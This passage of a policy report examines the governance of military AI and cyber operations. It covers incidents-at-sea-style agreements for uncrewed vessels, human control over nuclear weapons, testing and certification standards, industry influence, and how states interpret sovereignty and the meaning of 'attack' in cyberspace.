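The proposed agreement on autonomous incidents is modeled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft followed and harassed one another at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS Walker, collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. Representatives of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It was separate from the SALT I arms control accord, which was concluded at the same summit, although CNAS describes it as part of that accord.

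Its rules governed how the two navies behaved and did not limit the size of their fleets. Ships shadowing the other navy had to stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, or shine searchlights onto a ship's bridge. Pilots could not stage mock attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Captains were to signal their intentions using recognised international codes and warn others when submarines were exercising nearby. Each side was also to broadcast warnings of activity on the high seas that would endanger ships or aircraft, as a rule three to five days ahead. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés, and officers from both sides met each year to review complaints.

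American officials later reported that dangerous incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. This is encouraging but imperfect evidence that the agreement worked, because the counts came from one side and the agreement began during a general improvement in relations, which might have reduced harassment anyway. Incidents also continued, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet territorial waters. The agreement probably survived largely because its annual meetings let naval officers raise a reckless manoeuvre with the other navy without turning it into a diplomatic dispute.

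Other agreements of this type have a mixed record. The United States and China signed a consultation agreement on military maritime safety in 1998 and a memorandum on air and sea encounters in 2014, but incidents between them have continued. India and China fought along their disputed border in 2020 despite several border agreements. CNAS nevertheless thinks those agreements probably reduced deaths, because both sides generally kept their commitment not to use firearms.

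An important advantage of such rules for autonomous systems is that a foreign navy can see whether a vessel keeps its distance, even though it cannot read the vessel's code. CNAS also suggests that a state could unilaterally declare that its autonomous craft will fire only if fired upon. If every state did this, none of the craft would fire first.

The temptation to defect is a major obstacle. During the First World War, submarines had to surface to follow the old rules on stopping and searching merchant ships, which exposed them to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. Uncrewed craft might face the same problem if an agreement required them to reveal themselves. Drafting is also difficult. The 1972 agreement set no minimum distance and relied on the judgement of experienced captains. Engineers who program a vessel to keep clear have to turn that judgement into something a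 computer can apply, so a new agreement would probably need numerical limits.

### An uncrewed vessel drifts towards a patrol

Suppose an uncrewed survey vessel loses its satellite link and its engine in disputed waters. It drifts at three knots towards another navy's frigate, six nautical miles away, so the frigate's captain has at most two hours to decide what to do. The vessel is unarmed, but the captain does not know this.

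**With no measure in place**, the captain sees a small craft that holds a steady course and does not answer the radio. It could be a broken survey vessel, or it could carry explosives, like the uncrewed boats Ukraine has sent against Russian warships. The captain can move away, send a boarding party or open fire. If the frigate sinks the craft, its owners will know only that they lost contact near a foreign warship, and may conclude that the other navy attacked without cause.

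A marked vessel displays an agreed pattern of paint and lights and broadcasts a radio signal identifying it as uncrewed. A captain who hails it and gets no reply then knows that nobody on board is refusing to answer. International collision rules already provide a signal for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre, two red lights one above the other, which would help here if the vessel still had power. But an attacker could use the same paint and lights. CNAS warns that marks are credible only if states have strong reasons to use them truthfully, and that a mark observers trust but misunderstand could be worse than none.

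**With prior notice**, the owners announced three days earlier that an unarmed survey vessel would work in a defined area until Friday, and gave a number to call. The captain can see that the vessel has left its area, which fits a breakdown, and can call the owners to ask. This is probably enough to prevent shooting if someone answers in time. But navies would announce routine surveys and keep quiet about sensitive missions, so there would be no notice for the vessels most likely to cause alarm.

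**With agreed manoeuvring rules**, both navies have accepted that a vessel that loses its link must stop or turn away before coming within two miles of a warship. This vessel has no engine and cannot comply, so a rule that covered only the vessel would make an accident look like a violation. The agreement would also have to cover the frigate. It could require the captain to call the owners first and keep clear if possible, and then allow the crew to tow or disable the vessel. It could also require that the owners get the vessel back and do not treat its capture as an attack.

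A rule on recovery would also discourage theft. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it only after several days of protests. Without an obligation to return captured craft, a navy could jam a vessel's link, wait for the vessel to stop as the rules required, and take it away to study.

The measures work best together, though none of them would stop a navy that wanted a confrontation. The captain can learn what the vessel is from the mark and who owns it from the notice, and the manoeuvring rules determine what each side may do next.

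### Human control over nuclear weapons

Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is the main limit on military AI that major powers have declared. The United States, the United Kingdom and France committed to it in 2022. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for it in Lima on 16 November 2024, in the first such understanding between Washington and Beijing. The two governments published the understanding in their accounts of the meeting, with no definitions and no means of checking compliance.

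The commitment would rule out automatic retaliation, which a government may want if it fears that a first strike could kill its leaders. The Soviet Perimeter system reportedly allowed this in part. CNAS notes that such a system could make a crisis calmer, since leaders sure of retaliation would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But a malfunction could start a nuclear war. CNAS adds that cheating on a promise of human control would do little harm, because most states would promise it only if they already practiced it. By the same reasoning, the promise probably changes little, though it may make a later move to automation more embarrassing.

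The Lima statement covers the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but AI can influence that decision much earlier. Suppose a warning system reports incoming missiles, estimates its own confidence at 95% and gives a president three options and ten minutes to choose. The president still makes the decision, so the commitment is met, even though nearly everything the president knows about the attack came from software.

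On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly demanded that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that Mexico proposed the text and that the First Committee passed it by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea, six of the nine states believed to have nuclear weapons, but not China.

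The UN's meeting summary does not record the opponents' reasons, but the text and the voting suggest some. The resolution covers whole command and communications systems, while the Western commitment of 2022 covered only actions critical to a decision on nuclear use. A government that uses software to route messages or sort sensor data might therefore accept the 2022 commitment but reject the resolution. The resolution also places human control in the context of abolishing nuclear weapons, which the three Western powers do not accept as a basis for near-term policy.

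This explanation fits the United Kingdom and France best. Neither opposed or abstained on the general resolution on military AI that the Assembly adopted at the same meeting, so they were not rejecting all UN discussion of the subject. The United States and Russia voted against both texts. The US sovereignty objection would apply to either resolution. Russia had not joined the 2022 commitment, and its vote may also reflect a refusal to let the Assembly set conditions for its nuclear forces. A resolution limited to the decision to launch would show more clearly which governments object to the wording and which object to any UN demand about their nuclear weapons.

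## Technical standards, testing and certification

The principles on military AI do not specify how many civilian lorries a targeting tool may mistake for rocket launchers. A technical standard can define how to count these mistakes and set a limit on them. But an armed force does not have to follow a standard until someone with authority or money requires it.

### How a standard reaches an armed force

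In the earlier example, an air force wants software to mark probable launchers in drone video. A standards body agrees on a test for such software. The defence ministry writes that test into its contract, so the supplier gets paid only if the software passes. A test centre runs the software on footage the supplier has never seen. An allied air force that receives the marks in a joint operation then accepts the test result instead of repeating the test.

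The drafters of a standard may take so long that the technology changes before they finish, or they may choose a test that every committee member's product already passes. A ministry in a hurry may leave the standard out of the contract, or cite it without setting a pass mark. The test centre may have too little realistic footage to test the system properly. Even after a sound test, the supplier may update the software a month later, and the certificate then no longer covers the version in use.

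A government has the most leverage at the contract stage, because a supplier that wants the sale has to accept its terms. A February 2026 report on procurement by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) recommended that states adapt their buying procedures to their commitments on responsible AI and publish what they expect of suppliers. NATO's quality-assurance standards for suppliers, known as AQAP, show how strong this leverage can be. *Defence Builder Accelerator held workshop on implementing NATO standards for defence-tech companies* describes a workshop where young defence companies learned which measures to build in early so that they could later obtain AQAP certification and sell abroad.

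Small buyers have less leverage. Gupta argues in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (2026) that states using foreign military AI inherit the design assumptions, training data and operating limits that a foreign product team chose. A state without its own test centre may also have only the seller's test results. Arguello proposes in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* that, before signing a contract, such states check suppliers, secure a right to audit and plan how to retire the system.

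An ally that receives AI-processed intelligence needs to know what the system's certificate covers. Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, said in May 2026 that sharing such intelligence raises the question of "whose model to use on what training data", with what assumptions and what confidence threshold. According to Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026), he said the allies were sharing even ordinary commercial data through exceptions and workarounds.

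### NATO's agreements and its missing AI certificate

In a NATO standardisation agreement (STANAG), allies commit to using the same specification or procedure, for example for ammunition or data formats. Each ally ratifies the agreement separately, may enter reservations, and must implement it in its own forces. NATO has hundreds of these agreements, and they mainly concern the ability of allied forces to work together.

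Technical standards can also remain in use after the conditions they were designed for have changed. Link 16, NATO's secure network for battlefield data, carries targets that a radar has already confirmed. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO's digital arsenal* explains that each radar or ship discards echoes it cannot identify before sharing data, although faint echoes from several systems might together reveal an aircraft. Newer command systems such as Ukraine's Delta combine the raw data.

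NATO allies pledged at their 2026 summit in Ankara to make their drones, AI models and a planned military cloud interoperable. The European Council on Foreign Relations warns that whoever defines the standards will control how allies upgrade their forces, and that standards resting on American software would replace one weakness with another. In late October, NATO demonstrated AI that connects different command systems as an alternative to its standardization agreements (STANAGs), according to Shephard Media's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement*. This could save years of negotiation, but software that translates between systems can make new mistakes and needs its own testing, whereas engineers can inspect a fixed message format line by line.

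In October 2022, NATO defence ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which is responsible for whether AI systems are safe to use. The board helps allies apply the six NATO principles through voluntary toolkits and self-assessments. On 7 February 2023 it began work on a certification standard for companies and institutions, due by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023).

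No public record shows that NATO has issued the standard. The alliance's revised AI strategy of July 2024 still listed standards, assessment templates and an alliance-wide testing "landscape" as goals. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) found the revised strategy's testing plans much more detailed than those of 2021. In May 2026 Lynch said the next few years would decide whether NATO applied its usual rigour to AI before the technology outpaced the rules. Until a certificate exists, an ally that accepts another's self-assessment is relying mainly on trust.

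### Civilian standards and the EU's military exclusion

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes standards, has a research group on autonomy and AI in defence systems. The group's 2024 framework sets out the decisions people need to make at each stage of a system's life, from first proposal to retirement. It has no pass-or-fail criteria, so nobody can certify a weapon against it.

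IEEE 7001, a civilian standard from 2021, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate scales for users, accident investigators and others. A defence ministry could require a specific level in a contract, which would give inspectors a way to check whether a system meets NATO's traceability principle.

The best-known civilian certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. An auditor checks whether an organisation assigns responsibility for its AI, assesses the risks, keeps records and corrects failures. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so a certified company could still sell a detector that fails in fog. The committee that wrote the standard includes national standards bodies from the United States, China and Russia, and is one of the few places where the three countries work on common AI terms and methods.

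According to RAIUK (2025), a British research programme on responsible AI, the OECD has catalogued more than 1,000 frameworks and toolkits for trustworthy AI without assessing whether they work. RAIUK found little evidence that any of them is widely used.

The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closest to making such standards compulsory. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and reach suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. A maker that follows the European standards written for the Act is presumed to comply. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them.

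The launcher software, sold only to an army, therefore falls outside the Act. If the supplier sells a version to border police, the Act applies to that use. IHL still governs how the army uses the software, but no EU law requires the supplier to keep technical files or anyone to check them before delivery.

There is a reasonable case for excluding military systems from the EU AI Act, because the EU treaties leave national security to member states and a law designed to keep products from harming people would suit weapons poorly. The case is weaker for software that sorts intelligence or plans supply routes, where the civilian and military versions can fail in the same way. A SIPRI report on the Act's lessons calls for the EU to harmonise its civilian and military rules. Defence ministries could already copy the civilian requirements into their contracts.

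### Turning reliability into a test

NATO's reliability principle calls for testing within a defined use. For the launcher software, a tester might require it to mark at least 90% of launchers and fewer than 1% of civilian lorries in daylight, over farmland without snow. These figures and those below are assumed for illustration.

To claim with 95% confidence that the software wrongly marks less than 1% of lorries, a tester needs to show it 299 different lorries and see no mistakes. If the software wrongly marked exactly 1%, its chance of making no mistakes on *n* lorries would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. If it makes one mistake, the tester needs 473 lorries to make the same claim.

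Testing under different conditions requires many more examples. Four kinds of light and weather, three kinds of terrain and two camera heights make 24 combinations, which at 299 lorries each require 7,176. The tester also needs footage of launchers, which are rarer and which armies try to hide. Computer-generated images can fill some gaps, but the tester has to show that results on them carry over to real footage.

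An officer cannot tell from a passed test how often an object marked as a launcher really is one, because that also depends on how many launchers are in the area.

| Where the software is used | Launchers | Lorries | Correct marks | False marks | Share of marks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known launch area | 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Quiet district | 10 | 1,000 | 9 | 10 | 53% |
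| Large town | 1 | 10,000 | about 1 | 100 | 99% |

The software finds 90% of launchers and wrongly marks 1% of lorries in every row. An officer who learned to trust it in the launch area would be badly misled in the town, so a certificate that omits where the software will be used could do harm.

Testers can measure some effects of changed conditions by withholding all footage from one season or region during training, then seeing how far the software's performance drops on it. Once the software is in service, people can check a sample of its marks each week and withdraw it if errors pass an agreed limit. These checks matter more for systems that keep learning, whose behaviour Breaking Defense describes as often opaque even to their programmers.

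Nobody can yet reliably quantify how well an AI system will perform in conditions its testers did not anticipate. Enemies create such conditions deliberately, with new decoys or altered data, so a system that passes a test against last year's decoys may still fail against next year's. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) found that proposals for governing military AI rarely address attacks on the systems themselves. General-purpose language models are also hard to test because users can ask them almost anything, which leaves no fixed set of cases to sample.

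There is also no agreed measure of how well an officer and the software work together. A reviewer who rejects most false marks in a quiet test room may approve them after ten hours on duty. Errors can also come from the data fed to a system. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) recounts allegations that an American strike on a school in Iran relied on out-of-date data, after an algorithm reportedly identified the target and human oversight missed the error. If the allegations are true, a test of the algorithm alone might have found nothing wrong.

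### National testing rules

The most detailed public rule on testing autonomous weapons is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test systems under realistic conditions and against adversaries who adapt, and retest them after software changes. Senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

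The contract terms that OpenAI published in late February 2026 still cited the January 2023 version of the directive, but the Pentagon's approach to testing had changed by then. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. A requirement for rigorous testing is less effective if fewer people are available to review the tests. Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 also created a body that can waive internal requirements not set by statute, and it listed testing and certification among the obstacles to fast adoption.

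Congress, by contrast, requires the Defense Department to report periodically on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Lawmakers can use these reports to learn how the department applies its rule, although much of the information may stay classified.

The British Ministry of Defence issued its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. Like the American directive, it is internal policy, and a minister can change it without Parliament's approval. An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks called for mandatory testing and more openness about how the United Kingdom uses military AI.

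The Netherlands tests whether each application works as designed and suits the setting in which troops will use it. It began with logistics, where its data are in the best order. Afina and Mannsperger also report in *Benchmark I* that a Dutch official gave the example of the Goalkeeper, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles largely by itself, using an optimisation algorithm that the Dutch do not class as AI. The Goalkeeper would fall outside a testing rule limited to AI but within the scope of Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons.

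### Certificates and flaw reports for cyber products

For more than two decades, governments have recognized one another's certificates for ordinary security products. Under the Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, a maker states what security its product provides, a licensed laboratory tests the claim, and a national authority issues a certificate. More than 30 countries have agreed to accept these certificates, so a firewall maker need not repeat the evaluation in each one.

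In 2014, members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement limited the certificates they must recognise from one another to those at the lower levels of scrutiny, unless a product meets a security profile that members wrote together. Some European countries recognise higher levels among themselves. A certificate applies only to one version of a product in one configuration, so a product can lose its certified status when it receives a security update, even if the update improves its protection.

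China and Russia are not members of the arrangement, although both use criteria based on the same standard at home. Recognition therefore works mainly among states that already trust one another's laboratories. Rival states could use the same test and still reject each other's results, because a laboratory controlled by a hostile government might overlook a hidden function.

Two further standards add practical detail to the UN norm on reporting vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147 describes how a product's maker should receive reports of flaws and publish remedies, and ISO/IEC 30111 describes how it should investigate and fix the flaws. Both are written for makers, so an intelligence agency that finds a flaw can keep it secret without violating either. In 2017 the United States published the procedure its agencies use to decide whether to disclose a flaw, but few other states have published one.

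Since September 2021, China has required product makers to report security flaws to its industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid people to share details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The ministry may therefore learn of a flaw before users abroad can fix it.

### A digital emblem for hospitals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has been working since 2020 on a digital emblem, a machine-readable mark that identifies a system as medical or humanitarian. A red cross on a hospital's roof warns pilots that the building is protected, but intruders who reach the hospital's server see no such sign. The emblem would make the hospital's protection visible to them. It would not add legal protection, since international humanitarian law (IHL) already protects the hospital.

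Researchers have proposed a digital emblem in the form of a signed statement, which a hospital could publish through the internet's domain name system. A national authority would vouch for the signature, as a certificate authority vouches for a bank's website. Military software could look for the emblem before it acted. It must be possible to check for the emblem without revealing who is looking, or attackers would skip the check to avoid exposing themselves.

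The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's protocols, formed a working group on digital emblems in 2025. The group started with requirements and architecture, and such specifications usually take years to finish. States would also have to decide who may issue the emblem and whether to give it formal standing, perhaps by amending the technical annex to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent encouraged the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to continue its work on the emblem.

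The main objection is that the emblem could guide attackers to hospitals, which criminals already extort. The ICRC answers that hospitals are easy to identify anyway, and that each could remove its emblem if it judged the risk too high. The emblem would help most in preventing errors by military operators who intend to follow the law, including releasing malware that spreads further than they planned.

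### Companies' part in writing the rules

Companies know how their systems fail, so states want their help with standards. The A Coruña summit text urges states to work more closely with industry to put the principles into practice. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), launched with the UN human rights office, sets out voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI. It went online on 29 January, and the two bodies presented it at the summit the following week.

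UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* is meant to give companies a common baseline and governments a clearer idea of what responsible buying looks like. It is still a proposal under development, although UNIDIR (2026) described it at the launch as an actionable set of guidelines. The framework lists Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors, along with others who chose to remain unnamed, but contributing does not commit a company to anything.

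Guidelines are more likely to suit real engineering work when companies help write them, but outsiders cannot judge whose interests shaped the text if some contributors are anonymous. SIPRI researchers Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun address this risk in the institute's essay *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture*, published on 26 November 2026. They define regulatory capture as industry participation turning into undue influence over policies, norms and standards. States insist that they alone make the decisions, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that formal control does not guarantee independent judgement.

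Valori's *IA militare e lobbying*, an Italian account of the SIPRI report behind the essay, describes how the influence works. Officials move into company jobs, executives use personal contacts, and companies fund research institutes, go to court or write conditions of use into contracts. Some suppliers of general AI models speak openly about the dangers of their products to present themselves as the only ones able to contain those dangers.

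SIPRI proposes that states define what role companies may play, adopt national or international rules on military AI, and train officials to distinguish technical advice from commercial advocacy. States could also agree on criteria for admitting companies to talks. Valori cites the World Health Organization's (WHO) framework for dealing with outside bodies as a model, although it governs the WHO's own partnerships and has no authority over military AI.

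The training proposal looks the most achievable, because a state can act on it alone. Adopting rules would leave companies less room to set their own, but states have struggled for years to agree on rules, and companies would also lobby over their content. Bruun and Goussac (2026) warn in *Collaboration without over-reliance* that the phrase "lawful by design" can lead states to rely on suppliers for compliance with IHL, when the duty to comply and to review new weapons belongs to the state.

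Industry influence can also support limits on military AI. On 27 February 2026 the US government designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued. The day after the designation, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract with its own limits, but Deccan Herald's *AI Ethics*, an opinion column, argues that these only bar uses that are already unlawful. The column also reports the objection that letting a supplier veto uses is like letting an aircraft maker choose which missions the air force may fly.

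Both concerns have merit. A company's conditions can restrain a government where no public rule does, but the company is not accountable to voters and can drop the conditions for business reasons. The campaign groups PAX and Privacy International claim in Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* that companies have already abandoned their own red lines. A limit that a ministry publishes and writes into every contract would at least apply to all its suppliers.

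To write such limits, ministries need technical advice from people who do not sell the product. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for AI experts from diverse fields to participate directly in regulation, and SIPRI recommends involving technical universities, research institutes and international organisations. Ministries would have to ask these experts who funds them, because SIPRI found that companies gain influence partly by funding research.

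## How states clarify existing law for cyber operations and military AI

Most of the law on targeting in war is older than the systems it now has to cover. Its main text, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, dates from 1977 and does not mention computers. Governments apply it to new technology by interpreting it. One state publishes its view of what a rule requires, and other states repeat that view, object or stay silent. Legal experts compare these positions and draft manuals, which military lawyers consult and governments later copy or reject.

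An interpretation that spreads in this way can gain legal weight through subsequent practice or customary law. Subsequent practice is what the parties to a treaty do in applying it, and it guides interpretation when it shows that they agree on the treaty's meaning. Customary law is general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it, and it also binds states outside the treaty.

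The law professor Rain Liivoja says in Articles of War's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) that the exact legal significance of states' published positions is unsettled. He argues that, at a minimum, they help to interpret treaties and are evidence of what states believe the law to be. Customary law also requires state practice, which is hard to observe when operations are secret. Governments have political reasons to publish too. Liis Vihul, quoted by the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian training organisation, says some use their positions to show adversaries "where the red lines are".

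### Agreement that the law applies

UN experts agreed in 2013 that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of information and communications technologies. In 2015 they listed the Charter principles they considered central, including sovereign equality, non-intervention and the ban on the use of force. They also noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, which come from international humanitarian law (IHL), but did not name IHL. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) report in *International law* that disagreement over how the law applies was one reason the next group failed in 2017. The 2021 experts named IHL, said it applies only in armed conflict, and recommended further study.

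Outside the UN, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together the parties to the Geneva Conventions and the Red Cross movement, adopted a resolution in October 2024 on protecting civilians from ICT activities in war. It reaffirmed that international humanitarian law protects civilians against the dangers of such activities, but it did not define an attack or settle the legal status of data.

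Nine months later, the UN working group's final report did not explicitly mention IHL, and it did not mention the resolution. In July 2026 Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, called the omission of IHL "especially regrettable", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Cuba, Russia and Nicaragua had been cautious about applying IHL to cyberspace. A common argument for caution is that discussing the rules of cyber war makes it seem legitimate. But a separate body of law determines whether a state may use force at all. The Swiss group replied that failing to apply IHL would only leave civilians less protected.

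### National positions and the Tallinn Manuals

In the UNIDIR report *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) counted 36 states that had published national positions by the end of 2025, 32 of which addressed IHL. This is the latest firm count. The EU told the Global Mechanism in July 2026 that over 100 states had published positions individually or collectively. Both figures can be right, because the African Union (AU), with 55 members, and the EU, with 27, each adopted a common position in 2024. Joining a regional text takes much less legal work than writing a national one, so the larger figure overstates how many governments have examined these questions in detail. For this reason, the Pacific Islands Forum asked for legal training and cautioned against rushing into talks on new binding rules before states understand the existing ones.

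The best-known expert texts are the *Tallinn Manuals*. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia sponsored their drafting. The 2013 edition covered cyber warfare, and the second, written by nineteen experts and published in 2017, extended to peacetime operations. CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page describes it as influential among legal advisers, but the experts wrote in a personal capacity and their rules are not binding. States could comment on the draft of the 2017 edition. Most of the states at one consultation were neither Western nor NATO members, according to Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0*, and Russia and China took part.

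The centre began a five-year project in 2021 to produce a third edition and invited experts everywhere to suggest revisions in light of state practice. Two scholars contributed text on the peaceful settlement of disputes in 2025, but there was no sign of a published edition by early December 2026. Schmitt points out in *Law Formation and Development* that an earlier expert manual, the Oxford Manual of 1880, helped form the basis of the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. For now, the *Tallinn Manuals* mainly give governments a detailed text to accept or reject when they write their own.

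### Entering a foreign network without causing serious harm

States agree that sovereignty applies in cyberspace. They disagree about whether it is a rule that a cyber operation can break or only a principle underlying other rules, such as the bans on intervention and the use of force. Intervention requires coercion in matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself, so most spying does not qualify.

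The United Kingdom has held since 2018 that current law contains no specific rule of sovereignty forbidding cyber operations that fall short of prohibited intervention. France took the opposite view in 2019, when its armed forces ministry said that a state breaches French sovereignty by carrying out a cyberattack on French digital systems or producing effects on French territory by digital means. The African Union's common position is more explicit. It treats any unauthorised access by a state to ICT infrastructure in another state's territory as unlawful, however little harm results.

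Most NATO allies fall between these positions. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a trade-press summary of a study by two CCDCOE lawyers, reports that most regard sovereignty as a rule in its own right. They would probably find a breach if an operation caused substantial harm, but not if its effects were negligible. They would judge the cases in between by scope, scale, impact and severity. The United States gives the British view some support.

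The table applies the three readings to peacetime operations. We inferred the entries from the published positions, because no government has ruled on these exact cases.

| Operation by one state against another | France and the AU | Most NATO allies | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a foreign ministry's emails | Forbidden | Probably permitted | Permitted |
| Leaves dormant code in a power company's network | Forbidden | Disputed | Permitted unless it is used to coerce |
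| Takes a tax website offline for two days and makes no demand | Forbidden | Depends on the effects | Probably permitted |
| Changes the vote count in an election | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden as intervention |
| Burns out a power station's generators | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, probably as a use of force |

"Permitted" here means only that the operation doesn't violate sovereignty or the related rules on intervention and force. The intruder may still be committing a crime under the victim's domestic law.

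The classification also determines how the victim may respond. A state can take countermeasures, such as disabling the intruder's servers, only if another state has violated its rights. On the British reading, a victim of the first three operations could usually respond only with measures that are lawful anyway, such as sanctions or expelling diplomats. The United Kingdom therefore keeps more freedom to enter foreign networks but has fewer lawful responses when others enter its own. The French position has the reverse effect and makes French intelligence operations in foreign networks hard to defend.

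Case law supports the French view. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice found that the British navy had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping mines in Albania's waters without permission, though the sweep did Albania no material harm. Supporters of the British view can answer that the warships physically entered Albanian territory, whereas hackers can operate from abroad. They can also point out that states spy on one another constantly and rarely call it a breach of international law. But states hide their spying, and concealed conduct is poor evidence of what they openly accept as lawful.

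States disagree less about which cyber operations are unlawful than about which legal doctrine applies. In 2022 the British attorney general, Suella Braverman, gave examples of cyber operations that could amount to prohibited intervention, including disruption of hospitals, energy supplies and elections. The remaining disagreement is mostly about spying, planted code and short disruptions, which are also the most common operations.

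The difference between the French and British readings also matters to allies. In 2016 American military hackers deleted Islamic State propaganda from servers in several countries, and officials in Washington reportedly argued over whether to tell those governments first. Under the French reading, the United States would have needed consent or some other legal justification for each country, while under the British reading, telling them was a matter of courtesy and policy.

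States with very different political aims can also support a strict rule. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) contrasts Russia and China, which invoke sovereignty to justify tight national control of the internet, with Western states that favour an open global network. A government can therefore agree with France that foreign intrusion is unlawful but disagree with it about most of what sovereignty permits.

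### Disabling a system without breaking it

The main dispute in wartime is over the meaning of "attack". Schmitt (2012) distinguishes the term from "armed attack" in *“Attack” as a Term of Art in International Law*. Under the UN Charter, an armed attack gives a state the right to defend itself by force. In IHL, an attack is a type of operation within a war, and Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines it as an act of violence against the adversary.

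The definition of "attack" matters because the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply in full only to attacks. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. In other military operations, forces have a looser duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Lawyers disagree about how much Article 48, which sets a general requirement to direct "operations" only against military objectives, adds to that duty.

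Everyone who has published a view accepts that a cyber operation is an attack if it is expected to kill or injure people or physically destroy objects. Liivoja orders the wider readings from narrowest to broadest. The narrowest adds operations that stop a system working until someone replaces parts, and most of the 2017 Tallinn experts drew the line there. A broader reading covers any operation that disables a system, and the broadest also covers operations that only corrupt or delete data.

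Israel says a cyber operation is an attack under international humanitarian law only if it is expected to cause physical damage. It argues that the law has always required such damage, and that militaries have never treated electronic jamming or economic sanctions as attacks. It does count indirect damage, so cutting the electricity at a military airfield is an attack if it is expected to make an aircraft crash. France says an operation is an attack if the target no longer provides its service, even temporarily, as long as the adversary has to act to restore it. It excludes flooding a propaganda website with traffic, which it compares to jamming a broadcast. Costa Rica would count ransomware as an attack. The Cyber Law Toolkit, an online database, collects these statements in *Attack (international humanitarian law)*.

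States also disagree about whether data is an "object", which matters because damaging an object can be an attack. Denmark and Israel say it is not, because nobody can see or touch it, but they accept that deleting data may be an attack if the deletion is expected to harm people or physical things. France, Germany and Costa Rica are among the states that treat data as an object.

The ICRC supports the wider view on both questions, though it treats the status of data as unresolved. It says an operation designed to disable a computer is an attack whether it uses explosives or code. It also warns that leaving essential civilian data, such as medical files and tax records, without the protection given to civilian objects would create an important gap.

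| Operation during a war | Physical damage required | Loss of function is enough | Data are also objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware sets fire to a civilian power station | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Malware disables a civilian bank's payments for a week, with nothing broken | Not an attack | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Malware deletes civilian pension records, but the computers still work | Not an attack | Not an attack | Forbidden |
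| Malware disables a military network that civilians also use | Not an attack | Permitted if civilian harm is not excessive | Permitted on the same test, which also counts lost civilian data |
| An intruder copies files | Not an attack | Not an attack | Not an attack |

"Not an attack" does not always mean lawful. Hospitals, for example, have special protection whatever the definition of an attack.

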